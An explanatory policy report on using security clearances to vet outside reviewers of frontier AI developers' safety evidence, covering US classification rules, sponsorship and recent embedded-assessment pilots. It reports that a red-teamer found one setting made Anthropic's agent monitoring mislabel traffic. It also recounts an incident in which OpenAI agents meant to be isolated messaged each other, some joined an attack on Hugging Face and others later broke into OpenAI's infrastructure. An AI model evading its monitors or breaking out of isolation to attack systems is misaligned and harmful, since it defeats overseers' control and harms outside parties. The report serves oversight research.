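# Security Clearances for Outside Experts Reviewing Frontier AI Safety Evidence

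## What a security clearance is and who reviews AI safety evidence now

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Governments created clearances to protect their own secrets, but one proposal for overseeing artificial intelligence would use them to vet the outside experts who check whether AI companies' safety claims are true.

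The proposal responds to the fact that developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims that nobody can test from the outside. A developer may state, for example, that its monitoring software would catch an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaking its rules. Only someone who sees how the monitoring works can check that, and the developer has good reasons to keep the details secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They also accept that many of the missing details should stay confidential. So someone has to examine those details on the public's behalf, and the developer has to give that person access.

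### Safety evidence and what a leak could do

Safety evidence is the non-public material that bears on whether a developer's safety claims are true. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of how outsiders could work inside developers, give a long list of examples, from agent logs to board minutes. The main kinds are these:

| Safety evidence | What a reviewer can check with it | Whom a leak could hurt |
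|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and transcripts | Whether the tests were strong enough to support the published conclusion | The developer, and the public if the transcripts contain dangerous answers |
| Incident reports and agent logs | Whether staff noticed a failure, passed it on and fixed it | The developer, and any outside company that the incident touched |
| Safeguard designs, such as monitor settings and the rules of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) | Whether an agent or an attacker could get round them | Everyone who relies on the safeguard |
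| Unreleased models and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Whether bad behaviour appears in training and later disappears from view | The developer, and the public if thieves misuse the model |
| Interviews with staff and internal messages | Whether daily practice matches written policy | Employees who voiced concerns in private |

The worst case in this table is theft through a reviewer's access. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who gained an evaluator's access could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor. Commercial loss is the more ordinary worry, since a reviewer who moves to a competitor takes along what they learned about how the first company trains its models.

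Developers also fear that lawsuits could expose what they share with reviewers. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, which the bank had commissioned. A plaintiff may likewise obtain incident reports that a developer has shared with a reviewer, however thoroughly the reviewer was vetted.

Some of the dangerous material belongs to the reviewers. One tester told Axios that responsible testing with unpublished software flaws would mean buying them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

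### How a clearance works

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material with extra access controls, and people who work with the most closely held SCI have what officials call a TS/SCI clearance.

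A security clearance does not by itself entitle its holder to see classified documents. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, a person may see a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Need-to-know is a separate decision that the person requires particular information for their work. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to open a Top Secret file on satellites.

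People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; a government agency or an organisation that itself has a clearance must sponsor them. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, for decades the Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and conduct interviews, which for higher-level clearances include employers, neighbours and friends. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most federal investigations. Adjudicators then decide, using 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct. A successful applicant signs the nondisclosure agreement and attends a briefing on how to handle the material; SCI requires a further agreement and briefing. Clearance holders then undergo continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of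 criminal, financial and other records to detect new problems.

The UK has similar levels, with Security Check for regular work with Secret material and Developed Vetting for Top Secret. In the European Union, national authorities vet people, including for access to the EU's own classified documents.

The clearance system protects government secrets. A developer's agent logs are the developer's secrets, and nobody needs a clearance to read them unless a government has classified them. A clearance also does not entitle a reviewer to see them. The developer would still decide which reviewer needs to know what, unless a law took that decision away. Adjudicators assess loyalty, reliability and exposure to pressure, but not whether a reviewer is independent of the company under review, which is what a sceptical public most wants to know.

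Clearances are a better fit where a test itself draws on government secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says third-party assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. Someone who compares a model's answers about weapons with classified facts needs a clearance, but most review of safety evidence does not involve government secrets.

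### Who reviews now, and on what terms

A few specialist organisations do most of the independent technical work. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how they misbehave, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

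METR's test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is typical of this older arrangement. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model, a version without the usual refusals and the model's raw reasoning, along with updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. For METR's broader Frontier Risk Report, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information without requiring approval of the text, according to Charnock and colleagues. Terms vary from deal to deal, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees them.

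Commercial firms do some of the work too, though it can be hard to tell whether a firm is acting as a reviewer or a supplier. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organisations in OpenAI's current assessment programme. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developers they assess.

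The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test frontier models. Their staff work for governments rather than developers, so the question of clearances arises more naturally for them than for METR. Despite CAISI's government status, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, lists it with METR and Apollo among evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. In an early account of its work, AISI favoured testing models at intervals throughout their life cycle over relying on a single check before release.

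### The two pilots of 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside reviewers get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues count two such assessments before the autumn of 2026.

The first took place at Anthropic in March. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking in order to test) part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems mislabel agent traffic, so the monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers inside access. But only one person did the review, and it covered only part of one system.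 METR and Anthropic had only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix the weaknesses.

The second pilot followed an actual incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits in July and August. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

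By the end they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and fairly in-depth conversations with nine researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not pull it from its systems directly. Because they had so much text and so few people, they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

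OpenAI also had a large say in the questions and the report. The agreement listed seven questions and excluded all others, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were any good. The later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the engagement, and it limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the private version. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced judgment calls in the drafting and redaction.

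None of these reviewers appears to have needed a security clearance. Neither METR's description of the setup at OpenAI nor Charnock and colleagues' discussion of the two pilots mentions one as a condition. METR also began work on OpenAI's premises the same evening it reached its agreement with the company, July 29th, which left no time for a government investigation. One of the reviewers may hold a clearance for some other reason, but the access was based on a contract. Charnock and colleagues list personnel vetting among the safeguards a developer might ask for, along with company laptops and activity logs.

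Larger exercises are now under way. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team desks, company laptops and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't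 be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

### New demand for auditors

Two recent commitments will require more of this work. The first is the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies to the Trump administration. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration and six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire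 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the dated commitments covers vetting the auditors.

The second is Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation. Under this law, large frontier developers must hire an independent outside auditor every year to check their compliance with its section on frontier AI safety frameworks. This could be a narrower job than METR's, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework without judging whether the framework is good. The audit clause does not mention clearances or any other vetting of the auditor's staff.

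It is hard to say how many new reviewers this will take. A developer might satisfy the Accord with an arrangement it already has, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Still, few organisations are qualified, and thorough audits need many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team. Any vetting requirement would fall on this small pool of people, who already gain access by signing contracts.

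## What governments can classify in a private company's safety evidence

A clearance lets its holder see classified information, but most safety evidence is a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If the US government gave METR's staff Top Secret clearances, they would not gain the right to read OpenAI's transcripts, and leaking one would still not breach the classification rules. Clearances would matter only if the government classified the transcripts, and its own rules make that hard.

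### The conditions for classification

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, described it as the source of the current rules in August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the order, an official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

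- The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the president directly or by delegation.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
- The official determines that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

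Little safety evidence would fall outside the list of subjects, which includes weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Officials could often describe the damage from a leak easily, too. In March, for example, METR found that changing one setting made Anthropic's monitoring mislabel agent traffic, and an official could plausibly argue that a foreign intelligence service would like to know about this flaw. But Anthropic built the monitoring for itself, and METR was working by agreement with the company. The government did not own, commission or control any of this, so it could not classify the finding, however dangerous a leak would be.

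A government contract can make a company's safety evidence subject to classification. The order requires an agency's contractors and grantees to protect any information they produce and believe needs classification, and to send it promptly to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer that adapts a model for the military could therefore produce classified test results in its own offices, while its tests of a consumer chatbot stayed unclassified.

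The vaguest word in the conditions is "control". A 1995 predecessor of the order defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. The 2009 order dropped that definition without replacing it. Under the 1995 definition, lending an agency a copy of a file would not put the file under government control, because no agency originated it. A government lawyer could now argue for a broader meaning, especially if an agency held the copy and decided who could open it. The order bars officials from classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need, but under the order's own terms nobody can enforce this rule in court.

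### What officials may not hide

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. So an official may not classify a report on an AI incident to protect the developer from scandal. But the ban is limited because it depends on the official's motive. An official who sincerely thinks that a government report would help hackers may classify it even if secrecy also benefits the developer, and outsiders who cannot read the report will struggle to show that the motive was improper.

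Basic scientific research also cannot be classified unless it clearly relates to national security. That should protect general work on how neural networks represent concepts, but it gives less protection to research on how well models break into computers.

Officials have more freedom with compilations. They may classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something new that meets the conditions for classification. For example, a government team might gather public test results on ten models and work out which combination of the models would be most useful for attacking a power grid. The team could classify its analysis while the ten results stayed public.

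People with authorised access may challenge a classification, but they will probably have to wait. The panel that hears final appeals has more than 1,200 cases pending, and the Information Security Oversight Office attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their own deadlines. If an official cannot set an earlier declassification date, information normally stays classified for 10 years and sometimes for up to 25, far longer than any current model is likely to remain in use.

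Classification would also give government agencies a say in who reviews the evidence. The order defines need-to-know as a decision within the executive branch that someone requires the information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An independent nonprofit reviewing a developer on the public's behalf would need an agency to agree that its review serves such a function. METR, for example, already needs the developer's consent to see a transcript, and would also need an agency's consent if the government classified it.

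### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main exception to the ownership condition, and Executive Order 13526 does not change it. The act creates a category called Restricted Data. This covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has removed from the category. The category applies no matter who produced the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is Restricted Data from the moment someone works it out, before any official has reviewed it.

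The Department of Energy applied this rule to private work in 2001, when it announced that parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium, were Restricted Data. But the limits of this power are unclear. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the act can stop private citizens from publishing such material.

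Suppose a developer's testers got a model to produce a workable design for part of a nuclear weapon. The transcript might be Restricted Data even if nobody in government had ever seen it, and the developer could not simply give it to an uncleared reviewer. It is less clear whether the model's weights would also count as Restricted Data. Biology, chemistry and hacking have no equivalent category, so a transcript about engineering a virus would be subject to the ordinary conditions for classification.

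### Patents and controlled unclassified information

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government restrict private information, but only information in a patent application. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for a year at a time. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation. More than 5,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, including some on inventions in which the government has no stake.

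A secrecy order could therefore stop a developer from publishing a new safeguard that it had tried to patent, but could not cover agent logs, incident reports or staff interviews, because nobody patents those. A developer that fears such an order can choose not to apply for a patent and keep the safeguard as a trade secret.

Controlled unclassified information is material that agencies must protect although it does not qualify as classified. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) replaced agencies' separate markings with a single programme for such material, including business secrets. If a developer sends CAISI a confidential description of its safeguards, CAISI can mark and store its copy under these rules. Staff need a lawful government purpose to read it, but not a clearance. The developer's own copy is not covered unless the company holds it on the government's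 behalf.

Unlike the American rules, the UK's classification policy has no ownership condition. It covers information the government receives as well as information it produces, so a document that a developer gives to AISI gets a government marking, normally the lowest one, Official. But as in the US, the company's original remains an ordinary company document.

### Anthropic's nuclear safeguards

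Anthropic has already built a safeguard with the help of government secrets. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The company placed a version of its model Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where government specialists tested whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations with Claude from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic had begun running it on real traffic.

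The partners did this without clearing everyone who worked on the classifier, and the most sensitive knowledge stayed in the government. Government experts listed warning signs that separate work on weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let them share it with Anthropic's technical staff. The company then built and tested the classifier with artificial conversations.

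An outside reviewer under contract with Anthropic could test much of this safeguard without a clearance. They could check whether the classifier covers all the traffic it should, measure how often it flags a harmless physics question, and try to get round it with disguised wording. But they could not tell whether the government's list omits an important route to a weapon, because that requires comparing the list with classified facts. For that part of the review, they would need a clearance and permission from both the government and the company.

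### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has since built a larger programme around a classified test. Its basis is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, as Executive Order 14409. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and other advanced cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

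The government writes this test and produces the results, so the test and results can both meet the ownership condition even though private companies own the models. Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn its own model's score. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will reach the test's threshold. Outside experts also had no chance to comment on the criteria, though they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

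The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under another clause, this part of the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

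Government access must come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with limits on use and disclosure. The insider-risk requirement reflects the risk that government employees could leak too, though the order does not specify whether they need clearances to handle a company's model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and their own red-teaming results. The framework could therefore give the government a good deal of safety evidence, which officials can summarise in documents they can classify.

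### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes another Axios report, in which an unnamed official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

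Some of the terms leaked to the press. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the text, cites reports that the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with all access logged and restricted even for the company's own employees. If those reports are right, embedded assessors might be unable to use a model in the last weeks before release, when their findings would be most useful. A government that decides who may open a model also has a better argument that the model is under its "control", though there is no public sign that any official has tried to classify a company's weights on that basis.

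Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), objecting that the government is choosing which models may reach the market without oversight from Congress, the public or technical experts outside the executive branch. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus found almost nothing legible in them beyond the names of two officials, as described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

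On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what it held back:

| Records withheld | Length | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
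| The framework itself, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information, and privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 pages | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

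FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government now appears to consider the framework classified, although its own official seemed to call it unclassified in August. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if the agency decides document by document and its head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part personally or directs the work. The letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, predicts "grave damage to national security", which matches none of the order's three levels (damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage). Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

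The 28 messages show how a company's information can end up under a national security claim. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that came from the companies. Although the lists were private business records, the government could claim the exemption for the messages because they were government documents.

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry it most. A columnist at Semafor argues that the review is mainly meant to give the US government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks the critics overestimate what is in the framework, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide.

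These arguments support keeping the test secret much better than they support keeping the rules secret. Even the critics accept some withholding. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 groups from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay confidential but asks for its standards, requirements and structure to be released. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests export controls as a model, since the government has for decades published the thresholds at which encryption or computer hardware needs a licence while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that it do the same for AI and also publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Developers could then plan ahead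 while the test questions stayed secret.

It would not let anyone outside the government check whether the test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. But these centres would be much less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already funds work at them.

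### Six items sorted

The table compares how the rules apply to particular items when the developer has no government contract covering the model and the material contains no nuclear weapons data.

| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores from the developer's own evaluations | Protectable in another way | The developer produced them for itself. It can keep them as trade secrets and bind reviewers by contract. |
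| A bioweapons test set written by government experts | Classifiable | The government produced it, weapons of mass destruction are a listed subject, and officials could easily describe the damage from a leak. |
| Model weights | Protectable in another way | The developer made and owns them. Trade-secret law protects them, and export controls can restrict who receives them. |
| A monitoring log | Protectable in another way | It is a company record. Privacy law may also protect any users whose data it contains. |
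| An incident report | Neither, for the basic facts | The company wrote it, and outsiders whom the incident affected already know what happened. Technical details can still be trade secrets. |
| A government test result | Classifiable | The government produced it. If a leak would do no damage to national security, an agency can still treat it as controlled unclassified information. |

Small differences in the facts can determine whether the government can classify an item. If the developer hired university biologists to write the bioweapons questions, the government could not classify the questions unless the biologists had drawn on classified knowledge. The main protection would then be a contract, even though the questions might be just as dangerous as classified ones. Conversely, a monitoring log from a model running on a classified military network could be classified, because the model's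 work there belongs to the government.

The government can also restrict a model without classifying anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department invoked export controls and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. Protect Democracy notes that the department had never before used this power to control access to a model. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The weights remained unclassified and Anthropic's property throughout, and nobody needed a clearance to work with them.

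If the NSA and a developer ran similar hacking tests on the same model and got the same score, the NSA could classify its result while the developer could still publish its own. A reviewer without a clearance could then examine how the developer reached its score, but could not learn that the NSA had confirmed it.

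## How a reviewer and an organisation get sponsored for a clearance

A reviewer who wanted to see the NSA's result could not apply for a clearance on their own. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which sets the basic US rules on access to classified information, an agency grants a clearance so that a person can do a particular government job. Someone without such a job has no need for the information, so METR or Apollo Research would first have to find an agency that wanted to show them classified material.

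### What a sponsor must show

The order lets agencies clear only "employees", but it defines the word to include consultants, contractors, grantees, people on loan from other organisations, and anyone else whom the agency head determines "acts for or on behalf of an agency". An agency head could therefore clear a METR researcher without waiting for Congress, but the researcher would be working on the agency's behalf.

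A clearance requires a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access" at the level requested. Agencies must keep the number of cleared people to the minimum their work requires, and the order prohibits requests beyond actual needs. If someone needs access for a single project, the agency must set a date or event that ends the access and limit them to information about that project. Access ends when the person no longer needs it, and the agency's decision on that point is final.

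These rules prevent the government from granting clearances just as proof of good character. If a developer agreed to admit any reviewer with a Top Secret clearance, but the review involved only the company's own transcripts, no agency could honestly say that the reviewer needed classified information, and granting a clearance just to satisfy the developer would break the order. The developer could still choose people who already had clearances from other work, but that would favour former officials and defence contractors over academics.

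The rules also make it hard to keep a pool of cleared reviewers ready for emergencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), which governs contractors' handling of classified information, forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". In July, METR started work at OpenAI on the day of their agreement, but reviewers who needed clearances could do this only if they already had them. An agency could perhaps get round the ban with a standing contract for incident reviews, because it can foresee needing reviewers before it knows what the next incident will be.

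Recent AI policy has not created such a sponsor. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up the NSA's classified test, does not direct any agency to sponsor outside reviewers. Stan reports that developers will hire the external auditors under the White House Accord. No agency will therefore automatically have a reason to request clearances for them.

### What a facility clearance demands

If a reviewer works for a government contractor, their employer normally needs a clearance too, called a facility clearance. The conditions for it are set out in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most cases. These conditions would affect a nonprofit evaluator with 30 staff and some foreign donors differently from a university that hires internationally and publishes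 its research openly.

Both would first need work that requires access to classified information and serves a US or foreign government. An ordinary audit for a developer would not qualify. The rules cover grants and cooperative research agreements as well as paid contracts. Under a cooperative research agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but cannot give it money, so the nonprofit could work with CAISI without taking its funds. The university might turn down a suitable project from one of its departments, because many universities do not allow classified research on campus. MIT, for example, does such research at Lincoln Laboratory, in a different town from its main campus.

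The organisation then needs a sponsor, which can be a federal agency or a company that already has a facility clearance. A developer with a clearance for its own military work could therefore sponsor an evaluator as a subcontractor on that work. The evaluator would then depend for its clearance on the company it was reviewing.

An agency can request a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined task, but it must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. This might suit a one-off check of whether the warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier omit a route to a weapon. The clearance would cover only that task and the requesting agency's information, so another agency that wanted the same team would have to make its own request.

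Three officials next need personal clearances at the same level as the facility's clearance: the senior manager, the facility security officer, and the official who runs the insider threat programme, which detects misuse of access by the organisation's own people. They must normally be US citizens. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, one employee may hold more than one of these posts, so the nonprofit might need to clear only its director and one colleague.

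The government can also require clearances for board members and others with influence over the organisation, or it can let the board pass a resolution excluding them from classified information. A resolution can spare a university from putting dozens of trustees through background investigations. It must also state that the excluded people cannot harm the organisation's performance of classified work. That is easier to say of a university trustee who attends a few meetings a year than of a nonprofit board member who helps choose projects.

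### Foreign donors and foreign staff

The government also checks the organisation for foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning that a foreign interest has the power to affect its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Foreign funding alone does not prove such power. An unconditional gift from a Canadian foundation gives the donor no say in how a nonprofit runs its projects, but a foreign donor who supplies half the budget and decides each year whether to renew might have substantial influence.

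The organisation has to disclose its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, which has long asked whether it gets at least 5% of its revenue from one foreign source, or at least 30% from all foreign sources combined. For a nonprofit with an annual budget of $10 million, a single foreign gift of $500,000 would reach the lower threshold. Payment from the UK's AISI for testing work would also count as foreign income. If the organisation answers yes, officials look more closely. They consider the foreign country's record of espionage against the US and any security agreements between the two governments, so British money should cause less trouble than Chinese money.

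If officials find a problem, the nonprofit can propose a remedy. The manual's examples include reducing foreign income, showing that the organisation could survive without it, and separating the staff who do classified work from everyone else. The best-known remedies for companies, such as giving a foreign owner's votes to cleared Americans, would rarely apply to a nonprofit because it has no shareholders. Replacing a large donor could be harder than changing a company's voting rights, especially for an evaluator that also refuses money from developers.

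The university would have more to disclose, including foreign gifts, research contracts and perhaps trustees, though each gift or contract might be small compared with its total budget. It could keep its foreign researchers as long as they had no access to the classified work. Keeping that work from them would be hard in a department where people share offices, code and draft papers. A separate laboratory would help, but it would also cut the cleared researchers off from many of the colleagues who make the university good at AI.

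### Running a cleared organisation

A facility clearance creates continuing work. The security officer has to train cleared staff, and the organisation must inspect itself at least once a year, write a report and have its senior manager certify the result. A university's compliance office would handle this, but at the nonprofit it could take much of the time of someone who would otherwise be testing models.

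Government inspectors also visit, sometimes without notice, and may examine every area and container that the organisation controls, which could worry the nonprofit's other clients. If its office held transcripts from OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI might ask how the nonprofit would keep inspectors from seeing them. The nonprofit could store the transcripts and the classified material in different places, but it would need both the developer and the government to agree to this in advance.

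To keep classified material in its own office, an organisation needs government approval of its storage and security arrangements as well as a facility clearance. Intelligence material also requires a specially accredited room. The nonprofit could avoid this expense by reading everything at a government site or in another cleared company's building, but its staff would have to leave their usual tools behind. For instance, the reviewers of OpenAI's July incident used AI agents for analysis, which the nonprofit's staff could do only on computers approved for classified material.

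The UK's system is similar. A person or company needs a sponsor, and a firm that will hold Secret material on its own premises needs a facility security clearance linked to a government contract. AISI could therefore help a British evaluator it hired for such work to get cleared, but the evaluator could not get cleared before it had a customer.

### Routes without a facility clearance

Under the manual, US agencies can still clear individuals directly, which is much simpler for one expert than clearing their employer. The easiest way is to hire the person. Federal law allows an agency to appoint a "special government employee" for up to 130 days in a year, and many of these employees keep their outside jobs. CAISI could hire a machine-learning professor for two months, sponsor their clearance and ask them to compare a developer's test of hacking skills with the NSA's.

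This would work well for the comparison, but the professor would be a member of the government's staff for those two months and could not share the classified results with uncleared colleagues. Conflict-of-interest law would also apply, so a METR researcher in such a post generally could not work on a matter that affected METR's finances, such as a contract METR was bidding for, without a waiver or exemption.

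An agency can also clear an outside expert as its consultant, under its own procedures. Alternatively, the expert can consult for a cleared contractor. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). If a classified contract required an academic's expertise, Booz Allen could request a clearance for them. The rules would then treat the academic as a Booz Allen employee for security purposes, and they could normally read classified material only on the company's premises. The contractor would gain scarce expertise, but it would still decide which questions the academic worked on.

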